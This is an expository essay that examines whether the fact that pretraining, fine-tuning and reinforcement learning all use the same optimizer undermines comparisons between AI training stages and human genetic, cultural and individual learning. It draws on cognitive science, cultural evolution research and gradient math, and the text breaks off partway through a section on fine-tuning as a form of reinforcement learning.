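# Does Using One Optimizer for Every Training Stage Undermine the Comparison Between AI Training and Human Inheritance?

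## The comparison between AI training and human inheritance, and the objection to it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires its behaviour in stages. It first learns to predict a huge body of text, then trains on chosen example answers, and then attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. People also acquire behaviour in several ways, through the genes they inherit, what they learn from other people, and their own experience. Researchers and commentators often compare the training stages with these human sources of behaviour, usually to explain why models need so much data or to guess what values a model will end up with.

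One objection is that the routes of human inheritance work by different mechanisms, while the training stages all adjust the same numbers in the same network by the same method. On this view, the stages are a single process with three kinds of input and should not be matched with separate human routes. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what makes routes distinct and on how the stages behave when researchers vary one factor at a time.

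### Genes, culture and individual learning

The human side of the comparison comes mostly from dual-inheritance theory, which holds that two interacting inheritance systems, genes and socially learned culture, shape human behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces this tradition to work in the 1970s and early 1980s by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. The theory does not require culture to work the way genes do. In many of its models, learners make copying errors, learn from several cultural "parents" and pick up traits one after another, whereas genes arrive all at once at conception.

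Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people get from one another, by imitation, teaching or some other kind of social learning, and that can influence what they do. Social learning is usually contrasted with individual learning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls learning social whenever other people influence it, and individual when someone learns by observing or interacting directly with the environment. Individual learning is not an inheritance system by itself, because what a person finds out alone is lost when they die unless someone else learns it from them.

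Baking gives an example of each. A liking for sugar comes in large part from genes. A grandmother's recipe for sponge cake is culture. Discovering that one's own oven runs hot is individual learning. Henrich accepts that the last two overlap. Even a solitary baker learns in surroundings shaped by other people, who designed the oven and bred the wheat. The encyclopedia, citing the philosopher Tim Lewens, adds that this overlap makes it less clear whether culture has a channel of its own. A channel here is a route by which information or values reach a learner, with its own source, selection process, storage or persistence.

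### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase or decrease, such as reward or prediction error. The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights, given an objective and some data. It is usually a form of gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the objective, then moves each weight a small step in that direction.

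Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Suppose the model reads a web page containing the words "cream the butter and". It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The page continues with "sugar", so the optimizer adjusts the weights to make "sugar" more probable after those words. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective but changes the data. Each example pairs a question, such as why a sponge cake sank in the middle, with an answer that somebody has chosen as a good one, and the optimizer raises the probability of that answer. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) explains that developers load the pretrained weights and continue optimizing them, typically with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates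 the gradient from small batches of examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts at a problem, perhaps from a mathematics contest, instead of copying an example answer. A program checks each final answer against the known solution and returns a reward. The optimizer then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. For tasks without a checkable answer, the reward can come from human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RL again changes the same weights that the earlier stages trained.

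Models can also adapt without any training, through what researchers call in-context learning. A model that reads three examples of an invented code in its prompt will often continue the pattern correctly, even though its weights don't change and it retains nothing after the conversation. Several writers treat in-context learning, rather than any of the training stages, as the real counterpart of human learning.

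### Rival mappings

Several writers compare pretraining to evolution. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He reasoned that nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but imitating internet documents also produces a starting point for reinforcement learning, with knowledge and intelligence built in. He was otherwise wary of comparing models with animals, because animals came from a very different optimization process. He said that developers who train models to imitate human writing are building "ghosts".

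Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than knowledge itself. Three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every synapse in a brain, whereas a model's weights practically are its brain. Karpathy conceded the point but answered that during pretraining a model both absorbs facts and develops internal circuits for tasks such as in-context learning. Only the circuits resemble an evolved learning algorithm. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back and would like to remove some of them.

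Samuel Hammond also compares evolution to pretraining, but he treats culture as a separate stage. In a January 2024 essay on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he describes social learning as "post-training", the term for all training after pretraining. He likens life among other people to a kind of permanent RLHF, because social norms constantly reward and correct people. The pretraining data fits this mapping poorly, because it is almost entirely writing, which is a form of culture, and contains nothing that resembles a genome. Anyone who sorts the stages by where their information comes from would put culture at the first stage rather than the later ones.

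In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman goes further than Karpathy or Hammond and compares all of training to evolution. He groups pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as gradient descent, and compares human learning only to what happens in context. He points out that training and evolution are both slow, both compress an enormous amount of experience (into weights and DNA, respectively), and both can lose old abilities while acquiring new ones. He also argues that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so gradient descent would be a more efficient way to compute the same step. He admits that large models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, which is awkward for the comparison.

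Commenters on the forum LessWrong have disputed this kind of mapping. Ben Amitay's December 2022 post there, *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, matched the training loop with evolution, the weights with DNA, and human knowledge with what the model has picked up during the conversation. One commenter replied that about 99.9% of what people know, measured in synaptic strengths, comes from their own lives, and that neural networks have no bottleneck comparable to the genome. The same commenter was slightly more willing to compare childhood with fine-tuning. Another proposed matching DNA with the training code and a child's development with the training loop. Amitay later withdrew most of the post.

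Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already argued for something close to that last proposal. His table in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) matches the human genome with programmers' code, within-lifetime learning with training, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution. Part of this disagreement is about psychology and has little to do with AI. In an answer to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, and he named Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as members of another school that gives within-lifetime learning a smaller role. A reader who agrees with Pinker has more reason to compare pretraining with evolution than one who agrees with Byrnes.

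Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining and RL might both fall between human evolution and human on-the-spot learning, and that in-context learning might fall between long-term and short-term human learning. He was trying to explain a difference in data. Models read trillions of tokens, far more than any human, but they also start from random weights, while a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. On his account, the training phases need not match any human mode of learning exactly, and some human modes have no counterpart in models.

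*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a 2026 conference paper, compares evolution to reinforcement learning (RL) rather than to pretraining. It argues that RL on checkable answers is a genuine process of selection, because the model produces variants blindly and training retains the ones that work. It concludes that the resulting knowledge belongs to the system and not to the people who wrote the pretraining text. Evolution has now been compared to pretraining, to RL and to training as a whole. People who draw these comparisons mostly agree about how training works but disagree about which similarity should count.

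### The objection, premise by premise

In full, the objection looks like this:

1. Genes, culture and individual learning shape people by different mechanisms.
2. Pretraining, SFT and RL all change the same weights.
3. All three change them by gradient descent, and they differ mainly in data and objective.
4. Two routes count as distinct channels only if they have different update rules.
5. So the training stages form a single channel, and it is a mistake to match them with separate human channels.

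The objection applies only to comparisons that, like Hammond's, match different stages of training with different human counterparts. Buckman and Byrnes each match all of training with one human process, so they can accept the objection's conclusion without revising their comparisons.

This argument combines points that different people have made, mostly while arguing about something else. Quintin Pope comes closest to the first premise. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he describes evolution as a two-level process. It optimizes genes, which specify how a person learns, and that learning shapes the person's thinking. Gradient descent acts directly on a model's cognition, as lifetime learning does on a human's. Pope was writing about where values come from, and he used this contrast to argue for comparing AI training with human learning. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute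 (2025) similarly contrast brains, which both evolution and individual learning have shaped, with standard artificial networks, which go through one large training procedure.

The LessWrong commenter who mentioned the genome bottleneck also stated the second premise most plainly, writing that fine-tuning gives ChatGPT its distinctive personality, "stored in the same parameters" as everything from pretraining. The remark was one line in a list of differences between networks and people, and the commenter drew no conclusion from it about channels. Most of the third premise comes from Buckman, who groups all three stages under gradient descent.

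Amodei was discussing generalization and sample efficiency when he called it "a red herring" to say that RL differs from pretraining "in this matter", so his remark doesn't support the third premise. Patel had asked why developers build so many practice environments if models will soon learn on the fly as people do. Amodei replied that pretraining had developed in a similar way. Early models trained on narrow text generalized poorly, broad internet text fixed that, and RL is now moving from mathematics contests to a wider range of tasks. Broader data can improve generalization in both stages even if the stages have quite different lasting effects on a model.

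The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which usually goes unstated. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that the stages share a set of weights and an update rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) comes closest to stating the fourth premise in a passage about evolution strategies, a method that perturbs the weights at random, scores the variants and moves towards the better ones. The paper compares the difference between evolution strategies and ordinary gradient training to the difference between natural selection and conditioning. This sorts training methods by optimizer, but the paper does not suggest that only a difference in optimizer could separate two channels.

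Premise 4 also creates a problem on the human side of the comparison. Pope's contrast separates genes from learning but groups culture with individual learning. Pope's later essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes culture as better "training data" for the next generation's learning, which makes it a change of input to the same learner. If the psychologist Cecilia Heyes is right that people learn from others and from experience largely by shared mechanisms, a strict test by update rule would also merge culture and individual learning, two of the three human channels.

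### Other ways to tell channels apart

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to count inheritance systems, and the update rule is only one of the things they consider. Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, are a test case because they carry their own DNA and children inherit them from their mothers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012) sets out the argument that they are not a separate system because they store and copy information in DNA, just as the cell nucleus does. It allows that they might still be a separate channel, since they reach the child by their own route. Supporters of developmental systems theory hold that the causes of development are so entangled that it is better science not to divide them into channels at all.

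Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, who have done much to make the case for multiple inheritance systems, compare those systems using a checklist. The criteria in the tables in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inheritance Systems* include whether a system has dedicated copying machinery, in which directions information travels, whether new variation is random or targeted, and whether the system can carry unused information. Imitation and symbolic communication are both ways of learning from others, yet Jablonka and Lamb list them separately. Imitation passes on only what somebody actually does, while a written recipe can pass through generations of a family that never uses it. Copying machinery is one of the criteria, so mechanism matters, but it does not determine on its own whether two systems count as separate.

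Five criteria besides the update rule bear on the comparison with AI training. The table sets them beside it.

| Criterion | Genes; culture; individual learning | Pretraining; SFT; RL |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Natural selection for genes; learning in the brain for the other two | Usually gradient descent in all three |
| Source of information | Ancestors' survival and reproduction; other people; one's own dealings with the world | Other people's text; chosen example answers; the model's own attempts and their rewards |
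| What selects it | Reproductive success; people's choices about what to copy and keep; success and failure | Writers and whoever filters the text; whoever picks the examples; the reward |
| Where it is stored | DNA; brains and artefacts; brains | The same weights in all three |
| How it is passed on | Parent to child; between any two people; only if others learn it | Each stage hands its weights to the next |
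| How long it lasts | Many generations; as long as people keep teaching it; at most a lifetime | Depends on how much later training overwrites |

The objection is strongest when it concerns where learning is stored. But a strict storage test would also fail to separate culture from individual experience in humans, because a grandmother's recipe and a lesson from a hot oven end up in the same brain. Culture is also stored in books and tools, which is a real difference, though pretraining text is likewise stored on disks outside any model.

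The stages divide fairly cleanly by the source of what the model learns, but they match different human channels than Karpathy and Hammond propose. Pretraining and SFT both draw on what others have produced, so both look like social learning. RL looks more like individual learning, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Even this match is imperfect, because people write the problems and design the rewards, much as other people built the baker's oven.

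Selection can happen before the optimizer runs. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows this with a simple theorem about models that learn to predict published text already shaped by a filter. Such a model will recover the text's pattern of next-token probabilities if it can represent that pattern. Otherwise, it will learn the closest pattern it can represent, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The model inherits the results of the filtering without repeating it. Using the same optimizer at every stage can therefore pass on the effects of very different selection processes.

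Training resembles biology least in how information is passed on. Children inherit their parents' genes but not the synapses their parents formed through learning, whereas fine-tuning starts with everything pretraining left in the weights. Some researchers have tried to add a similar bottleneck to AI training. Kotar and Tuckute gave a language model a wiring pattern inherited from an outer, evolution-like loop, then trained it on 100 million tokens, roughly the scale of a child's exposure to language. The model performed as well as or better than two closely matched controls. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks evolved through simulated natural selection initially performed about as well as an unoptimized baseline, but quickly reached top performance with fine-tuning. This is close to what Patel meant by evolution supplying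 an algorithm rather than knowledge, but an ordinary pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge before fine-tuning.

A defender of the comparison can also drop the claim of shared mechanisms. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares learning in the weights with learning in context, using ideas from biology about when organisms should fix a trait and when they should stay flexible. Stable environments favoured learning in the weights, and reliable cues favoured learning in context, as the biological theory would suggest. The paper draws the analogy at the level of function and claims no direct equivalence with genetic or developmental mechanisms. Using an analogy this way is respectable if it predicts something, but merely relabelling pretraining as "evolution" or "culture" predicts very little.

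The same demand applies to the objection. If the update rule and the shared weights are what matter, then the stages should behave much alike when other factors are equal, and changing the optimizer should make a large difference. Experiments can check whether pretraining, SFT and RL leave different traces in the weights, and whether they erase different amounts of what the model learned before. They can also check whether some traits come from the pretrained model whatever the fine-tuning data, while others come from the fine-tuning, and whether the same lesson has a different effect at a different stage. Finally, they can measure how much changes when evolution strategies replace gradient descent.

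## Do people learn from others and from experience by different mechanisms?

The objection's first premise is that genes, culture and individual learning shape people by different mechanisms. Nobody disputes this for genes, since natural selection changes which gene variants are common in a population over many generations, without using a brain. Culture and individual learning are harder to separate, because the brain may well record both in the same way.

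### The case for a shared mechanism

Heyes, in *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012), argues that people use the same learning mechanisms to learn from others and from experience. She distinguishes learning mechanisms, which encode information for long-term storage, from input mechanisms, the perception, attention and motivation that supply it. On her account, the learning mechanisms are associative, meaning they form links between representations of events, such as a smell and a meal, and they work the same way whether or not another person is involved. Learning becomes distinctively social only when evolution or experience tunes the input mechanisms towards other agents, for instance by making an animal watch its companions more closely.

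If the two kinds of learning had evolved separately, a species good at one would not have to be good at the other. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compared 62 primate species using reports from decades of research. Species with more reported social learning also had more reported innovation, even after the researchers controlled for body mass, brain volume, ancestry and how much attention each species had received. The data were counts of reported behaviour, though, not scores on a common test.

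Two separate mechanisms that evolved together would produce the same correlation. Heyes therefore emphasizes differences between individuals of one species. Male zebra finches learn their songs from other males, and those with more complex songs needed fewer attempts to learn to flip the lid off a food well. Pigeons that quickly copied a technique from another bird were also quick to solve a different problem alone. But *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues), the main reply to Heyes, cites studies of sparrows and marmosets in which the better social learners were worse at learning alone.

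Heyes also looks at animals that live mostly alone, since they should have little use for a dedicated social mechanism. In one experiment, red-footed tortoises had to walk around a fence to reach food. All four that tried it unaided failed. Another four first watched a trained tortoise, and they made the detour and tended to turn right, as the trained tortoise had. Kendal and colleagues reply that even solitary animals meet mates, siblings and neighbours, so evolution could still have favoured social learning in them. Eight tortoises are too few to settle the matter, and *Cold-blooded culture?*, a 2025 review of reptile behaviour, describes the mechanism behind their success as still unclear.

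The two kinds of learning also come in matching types. Psychologists sort individual learning by the experience that causes it, and Heyes finds a social version of each type:

- **Exposure to one thing.** Animals change how they respond to something after meeting it repeatedly. Similarly, monkeys that have watched another monkey handle one object in a cluttered array are more likely to touch that object.
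- **A link between two events.** People develop an aversion to a blue square if they receive electric shocks when it appears. They also develop one if they merely watch somebody else wince when it appears.
- **A link between an action and a situation or result.** People learn from their own movements which ones will close a door. A guest who sees her host close a cabinet with his foot may start doing the same.

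Different mechanisms could still respond to the same kinds of experience, so Heyes looks for more specific signs of associative learning. For example, rats that hear a tone before a shock fear the tone less if they also receive shocks without it, because the tone then predicts the shocks less reliably. Heyes and her colleagues found a similar effect in human imitation. Volunteers practised closing their hand when they saw a hand open, and opening it when they saw one close, which weakens the usual tendency to copy. Half of them also made the movements on extra trials with no hand to look at. That group learned the reversed pairing less well, although both groups had practised it equally often.

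Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, used simulations to find out how much a single associative rule could explain. Their model is closely related to the reinforcement learning algorithms used in AI. One part of it learns the value of a stimulus *S* from the stimulus *S′* that follows it:

Δ*w*(*S*) = *α*[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *w* is a learned value, *u* is an innate value, and *α* is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the learned value. Suppose a young bird has no innate fear of hawks but innately dislikes alarm calls, with *u* = −10. Lind and colleagues set *α* to 0.1. The first time the bird sees a hawk and then hears an alarm call, the hawk's learned value falls from 0 to −1. The second time, it falls to −1.9. If the hawk had injured the bird instead, and the injury had the same innate value,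 the arithmetic would be identical. The dislike of alarm calls comes from genes, and the learning rule treats the call like any other stimulus.

With suitable predispositions of this kind, the model reproduced many forms of social learning, including simple imitation and learning to avoid danger. It could not immediately copy an unfamiliar sequence of actions, because it does not store the sequences it observes. People can learn such sequences by watching, as Heyes reports from experiments with finger movements. The simulations show that one rule could produce much of what animals learn from each other, but not that animals use it.

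### The case for specialized social learning

Kendal and colleagues accept that social and individual learning overlap, but they doubt that associative learning explains all social learning. Part of the disagreement is about scope, because Heyes's definition of social learning leaves out teaching and language, which Kendal and colleagues hold rely on specialist mechanisms. Leaving out language matters a great deal for the comparison with AI, because pretraining uses almost nothing but written language. Studies of tortoises following one another around a fence are therefore poor evidence about how people learn from text.

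Some of their evidence also concerns learning that Heyes includes. They cite a study in which children, chimpanzees and gorillas learned better from a living model than from an inanimate one. Closer attention did not fully explain the difference. The learners also seemed to encode the event more deeply and remember it better. If so, the specialization would be in storage, where Heyes says there is none.

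Researchers recording from part of the human anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, found activity that matched trial-and-error learning, but only when the person was watching somebody else. Kendal and colleagues take findings like this as a sign of machinery dedicated to social learning. Because the activity resembled ordinary reinforcement learning, the findings are better evidence for a specialized location than for a specialized rule. Two brain regions could apply the same rule to different inputs, and a test based on update rules would still classify them as one mechanism.

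Many of the experiments that separate the two kinds of learning also share a design problem. They make people's own experience the main source of information and social information an extra. Volunteers typically choose between a blue box and a green box to win points, while a thin red frame marks the box other people preferred. Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues (2022), in *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information*, tested whether this difference in status could explain the results. One group did the usual task. For the other group, the researchers swapped the roles, so people decided whether to follow a large red box showing other people's choice, and the colours became thin blue and green frames. The 31 people in the main analysis each did the task once on a placebo and once on haloperidol, a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor.

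Haloperidol slowed learning from the main source, whether that source was social or individual. The average learning rate, on a transformed scale, fell from 0.451 to 0.393. The drug had no significant effect on learning from the secondary source. The data were about 7.5 times more likely under a model with no difference between the two groups than under one with a difference, which is moderate evidence. Rybicki and colleagues acknowledge that social and individual learning might still occur in different parts of the brain or differ in their use of other chemicals such as serotonin.

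Nafcha and Hertz (2022), in *The devil is in the task structure*, also trace the conflicting results to which source an experiment presents as primary. Jennifer Cook, who worked on the haloperidol study, reached a similar view in a prize lecture, *Social and non-social learning* (2022). She first presented differences that are hard to explain with a shared mechanism, then argued that an important cause of them was whether a source was primary. She concluded that once experiments account for this, the two kinds of learning share mechanisms that depend on dopamine. Her research began with evidence for specialization but now mostly supports Heyes.

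Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, expects general learning processes and experience to explain much of the variation in social learning, but he thinks evolution has probably added some specializations, perhaps in the input systems. He also suggests that evolution may have adjusted settings such as the learning rate to suit social information, without changing the learning rule itself.

Heyes has since given specialized skills a larger role in her account of human learning, though she thinks people acquire them through culture. As Kendal and colleagues describe her 2016 proposal, only humans consciously assess who is knowledgeable and so worth copying. People can then pass on good rules for learning, such as copying recognized experts and ignoring amateurs. Kendal and colleagues think it plausible that such skills are important, but they also point to evolved differences between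 human brains and those of other animals.

If Heyes is right, a general learning mechanism can build a more specialized way of learning on top of itself. Karpathy similarly said that pretraining develops circuits for in-context learning in language models. In both cases, a learner gains a new way of taking in information without gaining a second update rule.

The first premise is therefore secure for genes but doubtful for culture and individual learning, at least where teaching and language are not involved. Counting culture and individual learning as separate channels requires a criterion other than the update rule.

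### Why people imitate

Even if people learn from others and from experience by the same mechanisms, human imitation would not work like pretraining. Byrnes, whose 2021 table matched training with learning within a lifetime, explains the difference in *Foom & Doom 2*. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. A person who hears a word can learn to predict its sound, but saying it requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate the predicted sound into those commands.

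He argues that people imitate others because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pretraining has no equivalent of this choice, because any selection happens earlier, when people write and filter the text.

Byrnes also imagines someone with no social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The onlooker learns that queuing leads to ice cream but has no reason to join the queue unless he already likes ice cream. Most people would also care about fitting in, or about what the man was feeling. On this account, people learn facts by watching others, and their own motives determine how they use those facts.

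Some of Heyes's evidence fits this account poorly. In one experiment, people had to open their mouth or their hand depending on the colour of a square. A picture next to the square showed one of the two movements, and people were told to ignore it. They responded more slowly and less accurately when the picture showed the wrong movement. More than 70 experiments have found effects like this, in which people start to copy a movement even though copying makes them worse at the task.

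Heyes explains this by the links people form while watching their own hands move. The sight of an opening hand comes to trigger the same movement, whoever the hand belongs to. This turns observation into behaviour more directly than Byrnes allows, but it mostly concerns short, familiar movements and can't explain why somebody takes up skateboarding. Heyes and Byrnes differ less on larger choices. Heyes suggests that children may be so keen to copy adults partly because adults reward them for it from infancy, whereas Byrnes puts more emphasis on innate social drives.

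If Byrnes is broadly right, humans depend on reward both when they imitate and when they learn by trial and error. In AI training, RL depends on reward, but pretraining and SFT do not, because they train the model to output whatever the example contains. In this respect, the training stages differ more than the two human processes do, even though the stages use the same optimizer.

This weakens the objection, which depends on the human routes being more distinct than the training stages. It also gives critics of the analogy a different argument, which is that pretraining is a poor match for human social learning because people choose whom to copy and a model in pretraining does not. That argument would apply even if pretraining and RL used completely different optimizers.

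### What survives the learner

The objection is stronger if it rests on how each channel stores and transmits information rather than on the update rule. A child adopted at birth gets her genes from one couple and her first language from another. Her genes are stored in DNA, which she can pass on without ever speaking to her children. Her language is stored in her brain, and she can pass it on to people who aren't related to her. Others can learn what she discovers for herself only if she shares it or they work it out from what she leaves behind.

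Pope uses these differences to explain why human abilities grew so quickly once culture was established. In his simplified account, each generation of other animals learns a great deal, but all of it is lost when they die, so only genetic changes accumulate. Humans pass part of what they learn to the next generation, which can then build on it.

Pope estimates the effect with rough numbers. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it still passes on about 120,000 updates in the time natural selection takes one step. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. His inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats one brain update and one generation of selection as comparable units, so the result indicates only the rough scale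 of the difference.

Humans pass on far more of what they learn than other animals do, but some animal learning also outlives the animal, so Pope's account of other animals is too stark. Reader describes black rats that strip pine cones efficiently to reach the seeds. Pups learn the technique by stealing partly opened cones from their mothers, and its spread has let the rats move into newly planted pine forests in Israel.

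These facts suggest a better fourth premise for the objection, which is that two channels are distinct if each can pass on its contents without the other. Genes and culture meet this condition, as the adopted child illustrates. Pretraining, SFT and RL mostly don't, because they all change the same weights. A developer who copies a model after RL also copies the results of every earlier stage. The developer can remove what RL added by going back to a copy saved before RL, but has no equally simple way to remove the results of pretraining and keep those of RL.

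This version does not depend on how the brain learns, so it would hold even if Heyes were right about everything. But it separates genes from culture much better than it separates culture from individual learning. A baker's discovery about her oven is individual learning until she tells her son, and then it becomes culture, even though her own brain may store it the same way as before.

### Text passed from one model to the next

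AI training can also pass on information through separate storage, but this happens between successive models, not between the training stages of one model. Pope notes that developers train each new AI from scratch. The new model can still learn from text that an older model wrote. This text is stored outside both models' weights, so developers can edit it or give it to a model with a completely different design.

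Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied this process over ten generations, using the language models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them to produce the next generation. Because each generation started from the same weights, whatever the previous model had learned was lost unless it appeared in its writing. The original model was rather like a genome that never changes, and the text was like culture.

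Without any filtering, the language became narrower. In the LLaMA-2 runs, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%, and the uncommon ones disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. The pattern of loss closely matched a curve from research on how people make language more regular.

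Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another raise the score if both name the giver, the gift and the recipient in that order. In LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

Choosing which passages to pass on changed this outcome. In one condition, a separate model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it could survive summarizing. Keeping the best 70% led to a final score of 0.48, compared with 0.33 for keeping a random 70%, which was about the same as with no filter. Both conditions used the same starting weights, amount of text and fine-tuning method, so the difference came from selection, which happened before the optimizer used any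 of the text.

The comparison with culture has limits, and Guo and colleagues call it a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. Their filter only evaluated finished passages, whereas human listeners take part in the conversation. The models were also small by current standards. Every generation began from a pretrained model that, unlike a newborn child, had already learned a great deal of human language.

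Text passed between models does meet the stricter test of separate storage and transmission, but it can carry lessons from every training stage, so it doesn't correspond to any single one. Suppose a model learns through RL to solve a certain kind of equation and then writes out its solutions. A new model can learn the method by predicting that text, without receiving a reward or any of the first model's weights. The baker does something similar when she leaves a note on the oven saying that it runs hot.

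## A three-answer model trained by imitation and by reward

When one model learns to solve equations through RL and a new model learns to copy its written solutions, both models' weights change by nearly the same formula. The objection's third premise is therefore stronger than it first appears, because the stages share most of their mathematics as well as an optimizer. But the formula does not specify who writes the training text, and that greatly affects what the model learns.

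### The three gradients

Let *p* be the probability that a model assigns to some text. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log *p* raises log *p* fastest. Each training stage moves the weights along an average of such gradients.

| Stage | Direction of the update, averaged over the data | Who writes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | ∇ log *p*(next token, given the text so far) | Other people |
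| SFT | ∇ log *p*(answer, given the question) | Whoever supplies the example answers |
| RL | reward × ∇ log *p*(answer, given the question) | The model itself |

Pretraining and SFT use the same formula, because the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. RL multiplies the gradient of that log probability by a reward.

Lambert (2026) derives the RL formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, and calculus gives ∇*p* = *p* × ∇ log *p*, so each answer contributes *p* × reward × ∇ log *p* to the gradient. There are too many possible answers to list, but the sum can be estimated by sampling answers from the model and averaging reward × ∇ log *p*. The average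 doesn't need the factor *p* because the model already produces each answer with probability *p*.

Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for that question, from each reward. Answers that do better than average then become more probable, and the rest become less probable. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because ∇ log *p* averages to zero over a model's own samples.

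### One question with three possible answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. It computes these from three scores, called logits, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. To raise log *p*(C), training pushes C's logit up by 1 − *p*(C) and each other logit down by that answer's probability. In a real network, the optimizer passes these pushes back to the weights that produced the logits. The RL rows below are averages over many attempts.

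| Training | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a demonstration of C | −0.70 | −0.25 | +0.95 |
| RL with a reward of 1 for C only | −0.035 | −0.0125 | +0.0475 |
| SFT on equal numbers of B and C | −0.70 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| RL with a reward of 1 for B or C | −0.21 | +0.175 | +0.035 |

When only C earns a reward, the RL update points in the same direction as the update from a demonstration of C, but on average it is only 0.05 times as large, because the model produces C in one attempt out of twenty.

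RL and SFT have different effects when B and C are both correct. RL pushes B's logit up five times as hard as C's, although both answers earn the same reward, and B's probability initially rises about ten times as fast. The push on each logit equals the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This expression resembles the textbook equation for natural selection. B starts out more probable, so its lead over C grows. SFT on equal numbers of B and C examples raises C's logit more, because C starts further below its share of the examples.

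RL can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. If *p*(C) were practically zero, a demonstration would push C's logit up by almost 1, while the expected push from RL would be practically zero. Even if *p*(C) were 0.05, a model that sampled eight answers would miss C about two times in three. Similarly, a baker who never thinks of resting her batter can't learn that resting helps by tasting her cakes, but she can learn it from a recipe.

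Cai, Fang and colleagues describe the same problem in GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the effect of a rare success. But if every answer fails, every reward equals the average, and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning* (2023) proved more generally that the expected gradient vanishes when rewards barely vary between a model's samples, even if the model is far from the best it could do, a problem that SFT need not have.

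These results count against the fourth premise, that only a difference in update rule can separate two channels. The same gradient descent step can teach C or mostly strengthen B, depending on whether the answers come from someone else or from the model itself.

### Fine-tuning on filtered samples as a form of RL

Several papers treat SFT as a kind of RL, which would seem to support merging the two stages. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples, using a sparse reward and a correction called importance sampling. In the three-answer example, C's reward would be weighted by 1/0.05, or 20, which exactly cancels its rarity. DFT, a baseline in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), does the reverse by multiplying each token's SFT loss by the model's probability for that token. In the example, this reproduces the RL push of (−0.035, −0.0125, +0.0475).

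The SFT and RL pushes also match exactly, apart from size, when a model starts training on its own successes. Suppose developers sample many answers from the model, discard every A and fine-tune on the rest. Five-sixths of the examples will be B and one-sixth will be C. The first SFT push is then (−0.70, +0.583, +0.117), which equals the RL push for rewarding both B and C, divided by 0.3.

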